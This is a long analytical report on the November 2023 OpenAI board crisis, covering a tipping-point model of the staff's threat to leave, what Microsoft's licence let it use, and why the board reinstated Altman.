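Suppose all 770 employees are alike. Staying is worth 10 points to each of them if everyone else stays, and this value falls linearly to zero as others leave. If a share *x* of the staff leaves, staying is therefore worth 10(1 − *x*). Leaving is worth a fixed amount, *L*. An employee does better by leaving when *L* is greater than 10(1 − *x*), or equivalently when *x* is greater than 1 − *L*/10.

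For any *L* between 0 and 10, there are two stable outcomes. If everyone stays, nobody gains by leaving alone, because 10 is more than *L*. If everyone leaves, nobody gains by staying alone, because *L* is more than 0. There is a tipping point between the two outcomes. If fewer people than that are leaving, those who have thought about leaving decide to stay, and if more are, even those who would have preferred to stay decide to go.

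| What a leaver can expect | Value of leaving (*L*) | Tipping point | Number of employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A job search alone | 2 | 80% | 616 |
| A Microsoft job, promised informally | 6 | 40% | 308 |
| A Microsoft job with all equity replaced in writing | 9 | 10% | 77 |

Without an offer from Microsoft, more than 600 people would have to leave before the rest followed, which is hard to imagine. An informal promise from Microsoft halves that number, and a written guarantee reduces it to the size of a large department. The offer has this effect even though, in all three rows, every employee would rather be at an intact OpenAI.

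In the game, the letter gave employees information about how many others would leave, which they had to guess when deciding whether to go themselves. Even if they doubted some of the 747 signatures, they only had to believe that 41% of the signatories meant it to expect that the tipping point of 308 would be reached.

Real employees were not alike. Someone with a large unvested stake had more to lose than someone who had joined in October. Leaving probably became more attractive as others left, since researchers care about whom they work with, and this would have lowered the tipping point further. The example also leaves out the board, which could end the standoff at any time by giving in. As long as that was possible, the best move for most employees was to sign the letter and wait.

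### Signs that the threat was real

The four people who resigned on Friday did so before Microsoft offered anyone a job. Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* reported that Brockman later named the other three, Pachocki, Mądry and Sidor, as part of the Microsoft team's initial leadership. Researchers considering following them knew they would be working for OpenAI's former director of research as well as Altman.

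Employees who disliked the idea of joining Microsoft had other places to go. Benioff promised that Salesforce would match the full cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who had resigned, and asked them to write to him directly. Jones also found people at Meta and Nvidia advertising openings. Mustafa Suleyman, a founder of the start-up Inflection, wrote "Come run with us!" An investor in OpenAI told the Financial Times that rivals were "crawling all over" its staff. These offers made it more likely that people would leave OpenAI, but less likely that they would all go to Microsoft.

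Some of the people best placed to judge believed the company was about to collapse. Murati testified that OpenAI "was at catastrophic risk of falling apart", according to The Standard's *In OpenAI trial former technology chief says Altman sowed chaos*. Sutskever told the court that he changed sides for the same reason: "I felt that, had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," as quoted by Hemmadi (2026) in *Sutskever's concerns about OpenAI collapse led to his turnaround on Altman*.

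It is easier to believe that Sutskever was afraid than that he knew what individual employees would do. CTech reported his testimony that he had deliberately stayed off the internet that weekend and at first knew nothing about Microsoft's plans or the staff revolt. The Financial Times, citing people familiar with the situation, reported that employees had been pressing him over the weekend to change his mind. These accounts could both be true if the pressure started late or came from a few people he knew well. He publicly reversed his position on Monday, which considerably damaged his standing with the other directors, and he is unlikely to have done so if he thought the staff were bluffing.

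### Signs that it was a bluff

In December 2023, Business Insider published interviews with current and former OpenAI employees that cast doubt on the threat. According to Sohail, one former employee called the threat to join Microsoft a bluff. A current employee said that no one wanted to work at Microsoft and called it the slowest of the major technology companies. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) draws on the same interviews and adds that staff considered Microsoft bureaucratic.

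They also doubted that Microsoft would pay. Its promise to match their compensation was only verbal, and one employee thought it unlikely that Microsoft would make up for the equity they would lose. Scott's vague wording made that doubt reasonable. Patel and Nishball were more optimistic and predicted packages of more than $10 million for people who had been at OpenAI for several years, but this was an outside estimate that did not bind Microsoft. Microsoft's own employees were another possible difficulty. The company had laid off more than 10,000 people that year and frozen salaries, and hundreds of remaining employees were reportedly furious about the offer.

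Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. This is understandable, since by Monday afternoon Altman had a good chance of returning, and nobody wanted to be one of the two dozen people who had not asked for him back. One employee did not think Altman was the best possible chief executive but pointed out that millions of dollars were at stake.

These interviews also have weaknesses, because they come from a small number of anonymous people who spoke after the crisis had ended well for them. By then they were comparing Microsoft with an OpenAI that had Altman, an $86 billion valuation and a tender offer back on track, all of which had been in doubt on the Monday. The same employees said that their equity would have been worth nothing if the tender had collapsed, which would have given them less reason to stay. Employees who dreaded working for Microsoft might still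 have gone there if staying at OpenAI looked worse.

That employees didn't resign en masse on Monday or Tuesday also proves little. Late on Monday Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, told staff in a memo that there was a plan and that "intense discussions" with the board would resume in the morning, which gave them good reason to wait another day. The directors were prepared to find out whether people would really quit, according to a person with direct knowledge of the negotiations, but the talks ended before the threat was tested.

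### How many would have gone

Pressure to sign affected the later signatures most. Employees who signed on Monday morning did so when Altman's return was in serious doubt, and they could not yet know that almost everyone else would sign too. The 200 or more who signed later were joining a majority. The early count of about 500, or 65% of the staff, is therefore a better guide than the final count of 747 to how many might have left for Microsoft. Even 500 is probably closer to an upper limit than to a best guess, since many of the early signatories must also have hoped that they would never have to go.

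At the lower end, Microsoft was preparing for hundreds of arrivals, and Patel and Nishball expected hundreds of technical staff alone to move. If the board had held out and Altman and Brockman had started work at Microsoft, roughly 300 to 500 people, or 40% to 65% of OpenAI's workforce, would probably have joined them within a month or two. Others would have gone to Salesforce, Google or new start-ups. This estimate is based on incomplete evidence and deserves only low confidence. It would be higher if Microsoft had committed in writing to replacing PPUs, and lower if the board had found a chief executive whom the staff respected and had persuaded Thrive to go ahead with the tender.

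It is very unlikely that fewer than a hundred people would have followed Altman, given how many of OpenAI's senior researchers and executives had publicly sided with him and how easily they could move. It is almost as unlikely that all 747 signatories would have gone to Microsoft. But losing only some of them could have put OpenAI in serious trouble, because the researchers who knew how to train its largest models were a small part of the staff and were the people Microsoft and its rivals wanted most.

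## What Microsoft could have used without OpenAI's consent

A few hundred researchers in LinkedIn's offices would have needed models, code to run them and processors to train new ones. Salesforce or Google could have hired the same people, but would have had to start without OpenAI's technology. Microsoft already had a licence to that technology and ran it in its own data centres. How much of OpenAI it could have rebuilt, and how soon, depended on its contracts with OpenAI, which neither company has published in full.

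### "Below them, above them, around them"

Nadella described Microsoft's position most boldly in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher for her podcast, On With Kara Swisher (2023). Swisher put the number of staff threatening to quit at nearly 600, so the interview probably took place on the Monday, while employees were still signing the letter that made the threat. "We have all the IP rights and all the capability," Nadella told her, and he described Microsoft as "below them, above them, around them". He said customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because Microsoft had the people, computing and data to continue the companies' joint work alone "without a blip".

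He was less confident when Swisher asked whether the crisis had worried him. He said any large turnover brought "key person risk" and then a risk to the whole team, and that in the end it came down to an organisation's "human capital".

At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo questioned Nadella about the "below them, above them" remark, presenting it as a sign that Microsoft controlled OpenAI. Nadella answered that he had been talking about the technology, Courthouse News reported. He said that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its position in the AI the two companies were developing. "It all just doesn't disappear," he said. "We have agency." He had wanted customers to know that "they can count on us", according to The American Bazaar. Nadella distinguished Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's intellectual property from control of the company, which he said Microsoft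 did not have, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Nadella’s Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft’s Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit* (Waters, 2026).

Nadella had something to gain from each version. In 2023 he was reassuring customers who had built on OpenAI's models, and in 2026 he was defending Microsoft against the claim that it had helped OpenAI betray its mission. But the courtroom explanation fits the original interview well, because he went straight on to describe engineering work on tools, infrastructure and "kernel optimizations", which are improvements to the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a processor.

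The phrase "without a blip" is harder to defend because, according to GeekWire, Nadella also testified that Microsoft had been "outsourcing essentially a lot of the core IP development" to OpenAI.

### An exclusive licence for two companies

Microsoft's rights came from the Joint Development and Commercialisation Agreement, one of the contracts the companies signed in January 2023. It had a term of about eight years, ending in 2030. According to the CMA, it gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property, apart from some that the contract excluded.

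An exclusive licence normally prevents the owner from licensing the same property to anyone else, and it can also prevent the owner from using it. OpenAI kept rights identical to Microsoft's, so it could continue selling GPT-4 whatever Microsoft did, but it could not have offered Google or Amazon the same rights.

Under the 2019 agreements, Microsoft alone was responsible for commercialising new technology from the partnership. OpenAI gained some rights to do so in 2021, and Nadella counted those rights among the things Microsoft had given OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reported. By 2023 either company could sell products based on OpenAI's technology, subject to restrictions that the CMA mostly redacted. One restriction limits what both companies may do with OpenAI's models, but the published text omits its terms.

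Microsoft did not need the board's approval each time it used a model, because OpenAI had already agreed to such use until 2030. However, the contract required each company to share revenue from its commercial use of OpenAI's intellectual property. If Altman's new team had built products on GPT-4, Microsoft would probably have owed OpenAI part of the revenue, even after hiring its staff.

Bankruptcy law also covers Nadella's example of OpenAI disappearing overnight. Under section 365(n) of the US Bankruptcy Code, a company that licenses patents, copyrights or trade secrets can keep its rights when the owner goes bankrupt and tries to abandon the contract, as long as it keeps paying royalties. But it keeps those rights only as they stood when the bankruptcy began, and the owner no longer has to supply improvements. Microsoft could therefore have relied on having GPT-4 after a collapse, but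 not on getting GPT-5 from OpenAI.

### Models, weights and source code

OpenAI owned GPT-4, including its weights, the learned numbers that make the model work. Microsoft was already running OpenAI's models in products such as its Bing chatbot and selling access to them through Azure, its cloud business, and it could have continued to do both on Monday without copying any files.

OpenAI had to host all its models and services on Azure, so even its unreleased models were very probably on Microsoft's machines. Hosting them did not give Microsoft the right to use them. A cloud provider may not use its customers' files without permission, and Microsoft's permission to use a model came from the licence.

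The clearest evidence of what the licence covered is a later contract. When the companies renegotiated in October 2025, OpenAI separated research from other intellectual property. The latter consisted of model architecture (the model's design), weights, inference code (which runs a finished model), fine-tuning code (which adapts a model to a particular task) and anything related to data-centre hardware and software. OpenAI wrote that Microsoft "retains" its rights to all of these, which implies that it already had them.

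The code for training a new model from scratch is not on that list. OpenAI also counted models as research if it built them only for research or internal use. In November 2023 Microsoft could probably have run and adapted GPT-4 within days, or within weeks if OpenAI had not yet handed over some of the code. Microsoft would have had a weaker claim to a half-trained successor in OpenAI's Azure account, and the people who had been training that model would have known exactly what they no longer had access to.

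### Training methods and the engineers inside OpenAI

Two companies with the same processors and similar data can produce very different models. Much of the difference comes from knowing how to filter the data, how to keep a training run stable, and which experiments have failed. Some of this knowledge is in documents and code, but researchers carry much of it in their heads.

Microsoft had bargained for access to these methods. The CMA found that OpenAI had a duty to disclose certain things to Microsoft, but redacted what they were. Later reporting gives some idea of what they included. Piedmont Exedra lists OpenAI's "know-how" among the things Microsoft received, and Fortune (2025) described the renegotiated deal as "still requiring" OpenAI to share many of its research techniques and breakthroughs.

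Microsoft could also place its own people inside OpenAI. Luciano-Adams reported that the 2023 agreement gave it the right to embed 20 engineers during the first three years. According to Piedmont Exedra, Microsoft would later be entitled to one embedded employee for every ten at OpenAI. Together, the reports suggest a limit of 20 in November 2023, about 2.6% of OpenAI's 770 employees. The later ratio would have allowed 77. Neither report identifies the teams the engineers joined. Twenty well-placed people could have learned how OpenAI's systems fitted together, but they could not have absorbed the work of several hundred researchers.

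Disclosure seems to have worked poorly in practice. The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030* summarises a report by The Information that Mustafa Suleyman's team had trouble replicating OpenAI's models after he joined Microsoft in March 2024 to lead its consumer AI work. Suleyman complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations, and raised the matter directly with Murati. OpenAI shared information selectively, which made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand techniques such as "chain of thought" reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in written steps before it answers.

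The companies had become more open rivals by then, so OpenAI may have been more forthcoming in 2023. But even with the licence, Microsoft's money and a legal right to information, Suleyman could not easily reproduce what OpenAI had done. Microsoft's own models in this period included the Turing family and the much smaller Phi. Without OpenAI's staff, it would probably have needed a year or more to train a competitive successor to GPT-4.

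The obstacle would have been much smaller if Microsoft had hired the staff. Jakub Pachocki, who had already resigned, had directed OpenAI's research and knew how GPT-4 worked without needing a disclosure clause. Microsoft could have put researchers who knew the methods to work on technology it already had permission to use, which no other employer could offer. They would still have had to rebuild tools, repeat some experiments and get used to an unfamiliar computing environment, so a large training run would probably have taken months rather than weeks to start.

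### Data

Nadella told Swisher that Microsoft had "the data", which could mean several things. One is the text OpenAI used to train its models, an enormous amount, much of it from the public web. Microsoft could have assembled a similar collection from the web pages Bing already crawled and the public code on GitHub. Cleaning and filtering the material would have taken months, even for people who had done it before.

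OpenAI's material from other sources would have been harder to use. Where OpenAI had paid a publisher or another company for data, the contract determined whether Microsoft could have a copy, and such contracts often forbid passing the data on. OpenAI had also paid people for examples and ratings to improve the models' answers. Microsoft could have used these soon after receiving them if the licence covered them. Otherwise, it would have had to commission new ones, which would again have taken several months.

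A licence to OpenAI's intellectual property would not have entitled Microsoft to copy ChatGPT users' chat histories into a rival product, because users had given them to OpenAI under its privacy terms. Microsoft could have learned from conversations with its own chatbots, but these had fewer users.

### Computing

Microsoft already owned only one of the essential assets, computing capacity, and had promised much of it to OpenAI. The 2023 agreements required Microsoft to develop and deliver a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy their capacity. Microsoft was also the only cloud supplier for OpenAI's research, ChatGPT and the programming interface (API) through which other companies used OpenAI's models.

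The exclusivity barred OpenAI from taking its work to another provider, but Microsoft had a contractual duty to keep serving OpenAI. If Microsoft had cut off its partner or given the promised supercomputers to Altman's team, OpenAI could have sued for breach of contract and might also have argued that it was free to buy computing elsewhere. Microsoft's other customers would have noticed too, and few businesses would trust a cloud provider that hired away a customer's staff and then cut off that customer's service.

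Microsoft could have put pressure on OpenAI without breaking their contract. OpenAI depended on Microsoft for every expansion of its computing capacity, and Microsoft could have been slow or strict in supplying it. The CMA found that control over computing gave Microsoft a way to exert "significant pressure" on OpenAI. Before the 2025 changes, Microsoft's position had already affected OpenAI's ability to commercialise its models and to collaborate with some companies that used other clouds.

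A mass departure would also have freed some computing capacity. With few researchers left, OpenAI would have had little use for the processors it had reserved for training but would still have owed money for them, so its directors might well have agreed to let Microsoft take those processors back. But ChatGPT would still have needed many processors for as long as people used it.

Microsoft needed no permission to use its own engineers' expertise. They had worked with OpenAI's engineers on supercomputing technology, and they knew how to run OpenAI's models efficiently because they did so every day. But a cluster large enough for GPT-4's successor would have taken months to free up or build, unless OpenAI had given up its own.

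### ChatGPT, the OpenAI name and the customers

ChatGPT and its accounts and subscriptions belonged to OpenAI. It had reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, according to GeekWire. In late January 2023, Altman told Nadella that it had 6 million daily users, the most it could then handle, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. A paid version at $20 a month followed on 1 February.

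Microsoft could have copied ChatGPT in days or weeks. It already offered a chatbot in Bing with the same model and many of the same features, but ChatGPT had remained far more popular. The licence would not have transferred ChatGPT's subscribers to Microsoft, which would have had to persuade each of them to switch. If OpenAI had lost the engineers who kept ChatGPT running, outages might have led some subscribers to switch.

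Microsoft also could not have used OpenAI's name for the new team. A licence to use technology does not normally include the owner's trademarks. Microsoft must have had some permission to use the name, since it sold a cloud product called Azure OpenAI Service, but that permission is unlikely to have covered a competing laboratory. The new team could have mentioned OpenAI only as its members' former employer.

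Companies that used OpenAI's models through Azure already had contracts with Microsoft and would have noticed little change at first. Microsoft could not have taken over the contracts of companies that bought directly from OpenAI, but it could have offered them the same models from the same data centres. For many of these companies, the main work of switching would have been legal review and some changes to their software, though large customers usually take months over such decisions.

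The two companies were already competing for this business. In August 2023 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies. Microsoft later told the CMA that the product had directly targeted its existing customers. That November, Microsoft's sales staff would have had an easy pitch, because they could offer the same models without the uncertainty over who would run OpenAI.

### The AGI carve-out

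The licence did not cover artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to the CMA, OpenAI kept exclusive rights to certain intellectual property, "including in relation to AGI". The word "including" suggests that the contract excluded other things too. "In relation to AGI" is also broader than AGI itself, and OpenAI might have argued that the phrase covered some of its most advanced unfinished research.

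Luciano-Adams, covering the 2026 trial, reported that Molo described the 2023 agreement as giving Microsoft expanded access that now included AGI. The CMA's account differs and is more reliable, because its officials had the agreements and both companies' submissions. Piedmont Exedra's report on the same day's testimony also supports the CMA's account, because it dates Microsoft's rights to post-AGI technology to the 2025 restructuring.

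The confusion may have come from a change the companies did make in 2023. The Decoder, again citing The Information, reports that they added a definition of "sufficient AGI". Microsoft's exclusive rights would end if OpenAI's board determined that its AI was capable of earning the maximum profits due to investors, even if it had not yet earned them. Microsoft had to approve the method for determining this. Microsoft's own maximum profit was $92 billion at the time, and David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, put the total for all investors at $275 billion, Luciano-Adams reported. OpenAI's revenue in 2024 was about $3.5 billion. It would have been very difficult to argue in November 2023 that GPT-4 met that test.

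Microsoft would have kept access to GPT-4 even if OpenAI's board had declared AGI. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that Microsoft could have continued to use existing models and risked losing only later ones. If most of OpenAI's researchers had moved to Microsoft by then, OpenAI would have had few later models to withhold.

### A ban on building AGI at Microsoft

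A more serious obstacle became public only in 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*, reported that the partnership agreement had barred Microsoft from pursuing its own AGI research and had capped the size of its models by limiting the computing used to train them. "For a company of our scale, that's a big limitation," Suleyman told them.

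Other reports agree that Microsoft's pursuit of AGI was restricted but differ on how broadly. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) describes a general promise not to pursue AGI. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports a ban on developing AGI until 2030. TechRepublic describes a narrower ban on developing it with OpenAI's research. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that Microsoft "can now independently pursue AGI", which implies that it could not do so before.

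None of these reports gives the date the ban took effect. It was very probably in force in November 2023, because Goldman and Kahn describe it as already limiting Suleyman when he arrived four months later, and its 2030 end date matches that of the January 2023 agreement. The CMA does not mention the ban, but it redacted several of the restrictions around OpenAI's technology.

The ban was a problem for the whole plan, because Altman's stated aim at OpenAI had been to build AGI and his new team was meant to carry on the same work. On the broad reading, Microsoft would have been hiring hundreds of people to do what it had promised not to do. The narrow reading would hardly have helped, because former OpenAI researchers would have found it almost impossible to avoid using OpenAI's research. The cap on model size was a bigger problem still, because it is easier to measure the computing that goes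 into a training run than to settle whether a project counts as AGI.

Setting up a separate company would probably not have avoided the restriction. Contracts of this kind usually bind a company's subsidiaries too, since otherwise a company could escape them by forming a new subsidiary. Neither Nadella nor Smith discusses the restriction in the messages that have become public. They may have expected to renegotiate it.

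That would have been a reasonable expectation. The cap would not have mattered for the first few months, while the new team fine-tuned existing models and ran smaller experiments. To enforce it, OpenAI would have had to sue the company that supplied all its computing, while short of staff and badly in need of money. A weakened OpenAI might have given up the restriction in return for computing or cash. But its consent would have been worth a great deal, and Microsoft could not have removed the restriction without it.

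### What employees could legally bring

US law defines a trade secret as information that is valuable because others do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. OpenAI's unpublished training methods almost certainly qualified. Staff who resigned could take their general skill and experience to a new employer, but they could not take files, code or specific confidential findings.

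Microsoft was in a better position than other employers because it had a licence from OpenAI, and using a secret with the owner's permission is not theft. A former OpenAI engineer could have used a method at Microsoft if the licence covered it and OpenAI had disclosed it. The legal risk was in using research that OpenAI had not yet disclosed or had excluded from the licence.

If a researcher had arrived at Microsoft on Tuesday and described an unpublished experiment from the previous week, Microsoft could have argued that OpenAI owed it that information anyway. But the researcher would already have promised OpenAI confidentiality, and OpenAI had the right to decide how and when to fulfil its own duty to disclose. A court might have sided with either company.

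Trade secret lawsuits can be expensive. In 2018 Uber gave Waymo, Google's self-driving sister company, shares worth about $245 million to settle a dispute centred on an engineer whom Waymo accused of downloading 14,000 files before he left. Such lawsuits can also fail. *Dommer om Musks søksmål mot Open AI* (Knudsen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge ended Musk's claims that OpenAI had stolen trade secrets and called it futile to continue. Microsoft would have been hiring hundreds of people at once, any of whom might have kept OpenAI material on a laptop. Its lawyers would probably have insisted that they bring none with them, and checking that would have slowed the first few weeks.

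### Asset by asset

The times below assume that a few hundred OpenAI staff, including several senior researchers, had moved to Microsoft. "Estimate" marks the entries that depend on contract terms the CMA redacted or did not describe.

| Asset | Owner in November 2023 | What Microsoft could do without new consent | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released models and their weights | OpenAI | Run them and sell access under its licence, sharing revenue with OpenAI | Immediately |
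| Inference and fine-tuning code | OpenAI | Probably use and modify it | Days to weeks (estimate) |
| Training code and methods | OpenAI | Use what the licence covered and OpenAI had disclosed | Months with OpenAI's researchers, a year or more without (estimate) |
| Unreleased models and research | OpenAI | Unclear, and nothing that fell under the AGI carve-out | Months or never (estimate) |
| Training data | OpenAI and outside suppliers | Rebuild the public part, and use the rest only if the licence covered it | Months (estimate) |
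| ChatGPT conversations | OpenAI, under its privacy terms with users | Nothing | Never |
| Computing for small experiments | Microsoft | Use spare capacity | Days |
| Computing for a successor to GPT-4 | Microsoft, with much of it promised to OpenAI | Build or free up more while still supplying OpenAI, and stay under the cap on model size | Months for the machines, and possibly not until 2030 for the right to use them at full scale (estimate) |
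| ChatGPT as a product | OpenAI | Offer a similar chatbot with the same models | Days to weeks |
| ChatGPT's users and subscribers | OpenAI | Compete for them | Never by transfer |
| The OpenAI and ChatGPT names | OpenAI | Probably continue existing uses, such as Azure OpenAI Service | Never for a new laboratory (estimate) |
| Business customers on Azure | Microsoft | Continue to serve them | Immediately |
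| OpenAI's direct business customers | OpenAI | Offer them the same models through Azure | Months, one customer at a time |

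## Why the board gave way

Microsoft could use OpenAI's models without asking the board, but only the four remaining directors, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, could reinstate Altman as chief executive. On Saturday 18 November they still had several ways of running OpenAI without him. By Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of them had agreed to leave.

The directors had few allies from the start. According to Toner's testimony, as reported by Field and Lopatto (2026) in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, they dismissed Altman without hearing his or Brockman's side, looking at their personnel files, or consulting Microsoft, other investors or customers. Secrecy had kept Altman from blocking the decision, but it also left almost nobody ready to defend it when it became public.

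### Keeping Murati

Murati looked like a safe choice for interim chief executive because she knew the company, was familiar to the staff, and had supplied most of the evidence in Sutskever's memo. But *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Murati did not want the job unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Murati was "remarkably passive" and, in Toner's words, was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have legitimized the decision herself by telling the staff that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal.

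Murati may have wanted Altman to manage better without ever wanting him dismissed. In her deposition, she stood by her criticisms of him but called them "completely management related". The directors told her of their decision only the night before they announced it, which left them little time to find out whether she would defend it.

Mira Murati's reluctance probably also helps explain why the board said so little in public. Its most specific evidence was her screenshots, and publishing them would have exposed her as a source of the case against Altman while she was interim chief executive and trying to bring him back.

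Between early Sunday evening and Monday morning, Murati and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. In one, Altman asked whether D'Angelo knew she had rehired him, and she said yes. The rehiring probably had little legal force, since the board could overrule an interim chief executive or replace her. But it showed the directors that if they left Murati in place, they would have to keep fighting their own appointee over Altman's return.

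### Merging with Anthropic

Over the weekend the board also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival AI company. Drew notes in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela had left senior roles at OpenAI in 2020. A merger could have given OpenAI a chief executive in Amodei, who knew the company well enough to run it, and researchers who could build advanced models if its own staff left.

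Sutskever described the talks in his 2025 deposition. He said the proposal, which he placed on the Saturday or Sunday, was for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors discussed it and then held a call with both Amodeis and at least one other person from Anthropic. Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all.

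After Sutskever's deposition came out, Toner publicly called part of his account false and denied having made the call with Anthropic happen. Marketing AI Institute reported her denial but overstated what she was denying. Its article says Sutskever identified her as the person who suggested the merger, but he testified that he did not know whether she had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her.

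In testimony for the 2026 trial, Toner confirmed that the board had discussed a merger and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She called it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Palazzolo had reported in *Anthropic Goes It Alone* in November 2023 that the board approached Amodei. If that is right, the idea came from OpenAI's side, though Toner's denial could still be true if another director made the approach.

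Sutskever's memory of Toner's enthusiasm calls for some caution, because he may have been quick to see her as Anthropic's advocate. In October 2023 she published an article that he remembered as praising Anthropic, and he thought it "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. At one point he had supported removing her from the board.

He did not know what the practical obstacles were, but the two companies' contracts suggest some. Microsoft could probably have vetoed a merger, and it had good reason to, because OpenAI had to run all its work on Microsoft's cloud, while Anthropic had recently taken large investments from Amazon and Google, Microsoft's main competitors in that business. Lawyers would have needed months to reconcile these commitments, but the directors had only days. OpenAI's employees were demanding Altman's return and would probably not have accepted Amodei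 in his place.

### Sunday night and Emmett Shear

The directors had not ruled out Altman's return that weekend. On Sunday evening, Altman told Murati that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", apparently meaning a new set of directors. He and Nadella had told D'Angelo that it would not work and that they needed to prepare "for plan b".

Later that night Altman asked her whether things were moving in a good or bad direction and said that Nadella and others were anxious. "Directionally very bad," she replied. "Sam this is very bad." The board had explained to her why it removed him and wanted a new chief executive in place that night. Altman asked why the directors had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". He offered to "just walk away" if that would help. When he asked who would replace her, she wrote, "New guy is rando twitch guy."

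Field dates this exchange to about 2:30 a.m. on Monday. That cannot be Pacific time, because Nadella had publicly welcomed Emmett Shear, the "twitch guy", at 11:53 p.m. Pacific time on Sunday.

Besides Shear, the board also approached two other outsiders, according to Palazzolo: Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub, and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI. In a statement that Sunday, the directors called their decision "the only path to advance and defend the mission" and accused Altman of a lack of transparency that had undermined their supervision of the company. Murati texted Nadella that she was "not putting [her] name on this", apparently referring to the statement.

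Fortune (2023) reported that Shear promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to find out what had led to the dismissal. He also said he would keep talking to employees and partners and reform the management team. His plan might have worked if the staff had been willing to wait a month, but within hours most of them were threatening to leave "imminently". The signatories included Murati and the chief operating officer, on whom any new chief executive would have depended. On Tuesday, Shear was in talks with the remaining directors while Altman negotiated his return.

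### "Consistent with the mission"

If the directors could not find a chief executive whom the staff would accept, they could still refuse to reinstate Altman and let people leave. At a meeting, the executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner answered that it would be consistent. Sutskever testified that she put it "even more directly than that". The staff made her remark one of the main complaints in their letter.

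Fortune (2023) reported that Toner still maintained in December 2023 that even OpenAI's self-destruction might "align with the mission", and that she regarded a company lawyer's warning about the directors' duties as intimidation.

Her position has considerable support in law. OpenAI, Inc. was a charity, and a charity has no owners whose investment its directors must protect. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School who testified for Musk, told the jury that a nonprofit's directors owe loyalty to its mission and may dismiss a chief executive who does not advance it, according to The Mendocino Voice. OpenAI also promised in its Charter to stop competing with another safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first, so it had accepted that its mission might require it to give up its own ambitions.

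A practical argument also supports Toner's side. If directors can never accept the loss of the company, a chief executive with loyal staff can overrule them by threatening to take the staff away, so the directors have very little power to dismiss him.

The argument against Toner is that if OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would still have known how to build advanced models, and most would have gone to employers with no charity in charge. The nonprofit would have lost both its influence over a leading developer and the future profits meant to fund its work. The collapse would have served humanity only if OpenAI under Altman was more dangerous than the same researchers working elsewhere. The directors' published complaints about his honesty and management do not establish that. Sutskever said he could imagine "hypothetical extreme circumstances" in which Toner would be right, but that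 in November 2023 his answer was "definitely" no.

Her position was easier to defend before Microsoft's offer, and she probably took it before then, since the staff were already quoting her on Monday morning. If OpenAI's researchers had scattered among start-ups and rivals, the development of more powerful models might have slowed for a year or more. Someone worried about the pace could reasonably have counted that delay as a benefit. But if the researchers moved to Microsoft together, they would keep their leader and gain an employer that already had the computers and a licence to OpenAI's models.

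### How the offer changed the bargaining

Nadella's announcement late on Sunday changed the bargaining position of everyone involved, because it changed what each side could expect if the talks failed.

| | If talks failed without Microsoft's offer | If talks failed with it |
|---|---|---|
| The board | A weakened OpenAI, losing people to several employers | An OpenAI without many of its researchers, and Altman leading them at Microsoft |
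| Altman and Brockman | A start-up that still needed money and computing | A laboratory that Microsoft would pay for and equip |
| Employees | Separate job searches | An informal promise of jobs together |
| OpenAI's venture investors | A chance to invest in Altman's next company | No stake in his new laboratory and perhaps a worthless one in OpenAI |
| Microsoft | Dependence on a damaged supplier, with its researchers going to rivals | The researchers in-house, at a cost of billions |

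The board's position worsened most. Altman texted Murati to ask whether it was time to send the directors the employees' letter. She said it "wouldn't matter", because they "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want his "hand on agi". If she was right, the staff could not change the directors' minds just by threatening to quit. But with Microsoft's offer in place, Altman would have gone on working towards AGI outside OpenAI with many of the same people, and the nonprofit would have had no power to dismiss him again.

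Toner's testimony supports this explanation. She said Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" for the directors considering how best to serve the nonprofit's mission, according to Luciano-Adams. It made the employees' threats to leave much more credible, she said, and gave Altman "significantly more leverage to demand his own reinstatement". She could give way and still believe that the mission came before the company if she concluded that the mission would be worse off with Altman at Microsoft than with him at OpenAI under a new board.

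The offer also gave the venture investors a stronger reason to press for a settlement. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, had said publicly he was prepared to back a new company led by Altman and Brockman. As Fortune pointed out, he and the other investors could not do that if the two worked at Microsoft. Altman's return was their best remaining hope of protecting their money.

Sutskever changed sides because he feared for OpenAI, and he testified that he was not worried about losing his equity. "It was a Hail Mary," he told the jury, according to Piedmont Exedra, using the American football term for a desperate long pass at the end of a game. He did not know about Microsoft's offer at first, but it may still have influenced him indirectly by making a mass departure more likely.

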